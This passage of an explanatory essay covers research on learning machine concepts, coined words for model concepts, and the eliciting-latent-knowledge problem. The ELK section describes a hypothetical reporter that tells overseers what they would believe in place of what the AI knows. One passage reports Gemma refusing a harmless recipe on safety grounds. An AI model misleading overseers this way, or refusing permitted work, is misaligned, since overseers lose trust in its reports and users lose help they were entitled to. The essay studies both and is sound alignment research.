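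The study has several limitations. It had only four participants and compared their scores with their own earlier ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The method finds only concepts that the network represents in a simple, linear way, and the teachability test removed any that another AI could not learn from examples. The study therefore shows that people can learn some machine concepts, but not what proportion they can learn. It also took place in a game with fixed rules, where a strong program can check whether a move is good.

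### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts like these. A familiar word can mislead people into thinking that a network's concept is the same as ours. For example, researchers used the name "sentiment neuron" for a part of a network that responded to whether a review was positive or negative. A new word would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from ours. It would also be easier to combine with other words in a sentence than a paragraph-long description.

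They consider the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can explain any new concept. They accept that this may be possible but think it would make communication too cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. They also consider the objection that machines' concepts will become more like ours as models improve, and reply that the gap is likely to widen once machines can do things people cannot.

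Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. In one experiment, they trained a word to mean variety and tested it by asking Gemma, a small Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

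That experiment taught a human concept to a machine. To go in the other direction, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to mean whatever Gemma rates as a good answer. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This revealed something about the model's standards, since the answers it rated lowest were often refusals. But the difference in scores is modest, and people still had to study examples to work out what the word meant.

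In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers asked a later version of Gemma to explain such words. They had trained one of the words to make the model answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms of it, its suggestions included "lack". They call this a "machine-only synonym", a word that affects the model in a similar way although people see little connection. A model can therefore attach an unexpected meaning to an ordinary English word, so a list of familiar words does not guarantee that people and the model share the same concepts.

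People may use a word in its normal sense and still have different things in mind. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and simpler shapes. The paper proposes that the AI show which qualities it is aiming for, so that the person can correct its interpretation as well as the finished poster.

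### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI's account of something is harder to correct when people cannot check it for themselves. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows in such cases eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem in 2021 using an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

An AI called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the owners carry out a given plan. To do this well, it may have to represent what happens to the diamond, perhaps in concepts that nobody understands. A second component, the reporter, examines the predictor's internal activity and answers "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people can answer that question.

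The resulting reporter could be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
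| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only when the camera is misleading. If developers left such cases out of the training data, both reporters would score perfectly. If they included one without noticing that the camera was misleading, they would label it "yes", and training would favour the human simulator. Preferring the simplest reporter may not help either, because translating from a huge and unfamiliar predictor could be more complicated than predicting what a person would think.

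A concept bottleneck has the same problem. If people supply the labels for a concept called "diamond in vault", the model may learn the concept "looks to people as if the diamond is in the vault". The score would then be readable and free of leakage by the usual measures, but wrong when the diamond is gone and still appears to be there, which is when the owners most need it.

One approach is to look for concepts without relying on human labels. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects the chess research to this idea and cites researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on systems more capable than people. They offer an "average-case" solution, which usually works but has no worst-case guarantee.

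### Could an automatic method guarantee correct translation?

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could provide such a guarantee. They consider an "automated ontology identifier", which receives a predictor and people's answers to a set of easy cases. It must return a reporter that meets two conditions:

- **Safety.** The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
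- **Generalisation.** It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The researchers argue that these modest-sounding conditions have an implausible consequence. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so developers can add it to the easy set, train another predictor, find another reporter and repeat. As long as they keep finding suitable predictors, the process can stop only when it has covered every case, including ones that people would find deeply unfamiliar.

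In unfamiliar cases, the right way to extend a concept depends on what people want. If a robot surgeon turned a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer digest any food on Earth. If the robot did the same to the diamond, its owners would not care. The reporter therefore needs information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to judge whether "healthy" and "still in the vault" apply, but its training data contained only answers to simple factual questions. For this reason, the researchers thought it impossible to meet both conditions using easy cases alone, though they had not found a formal proof.

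Critics objected to several steps. One pointed out that the process could keep improving forever without covering every case. For example, a reporter that classifies essays might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. The researchers agreed they might need a stronger condition, such as solving a certain percentage of the remaining cases.

Others objected that no real reporter is certain to be right, so small risks of error would add up over many rounds, as they do in a formal guarantee that covers many steps. The researchers suggested accepting an answer only when several reporters agree, each using a different kind of sensor. A critic replied that this agreement would add nothing if the reporters all made the same mistake.

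A more practical reply is that the reporter could output "ambiguous" when a concept no longer clearly applies. The owners could then use only plans that get a clear "yes", and would never need to decide whether a pile of diamond dust counts as a diamond. The researchers answered that recognising an ambiguous case also requires knowledge of people's values. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog.

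The reply still seems right for many of the cases that motivate ELK. When a thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, the meaning of "diamond" is clear and people are mistaken only about the facts. The dog is a harder case because people would have to discover a new fact and then decide how it affects their concept of health. Even if the researchers are right, their argument applies only to automatic methods that learn from easy cases. People could still study a model piece by piece and learn its concepts, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's.
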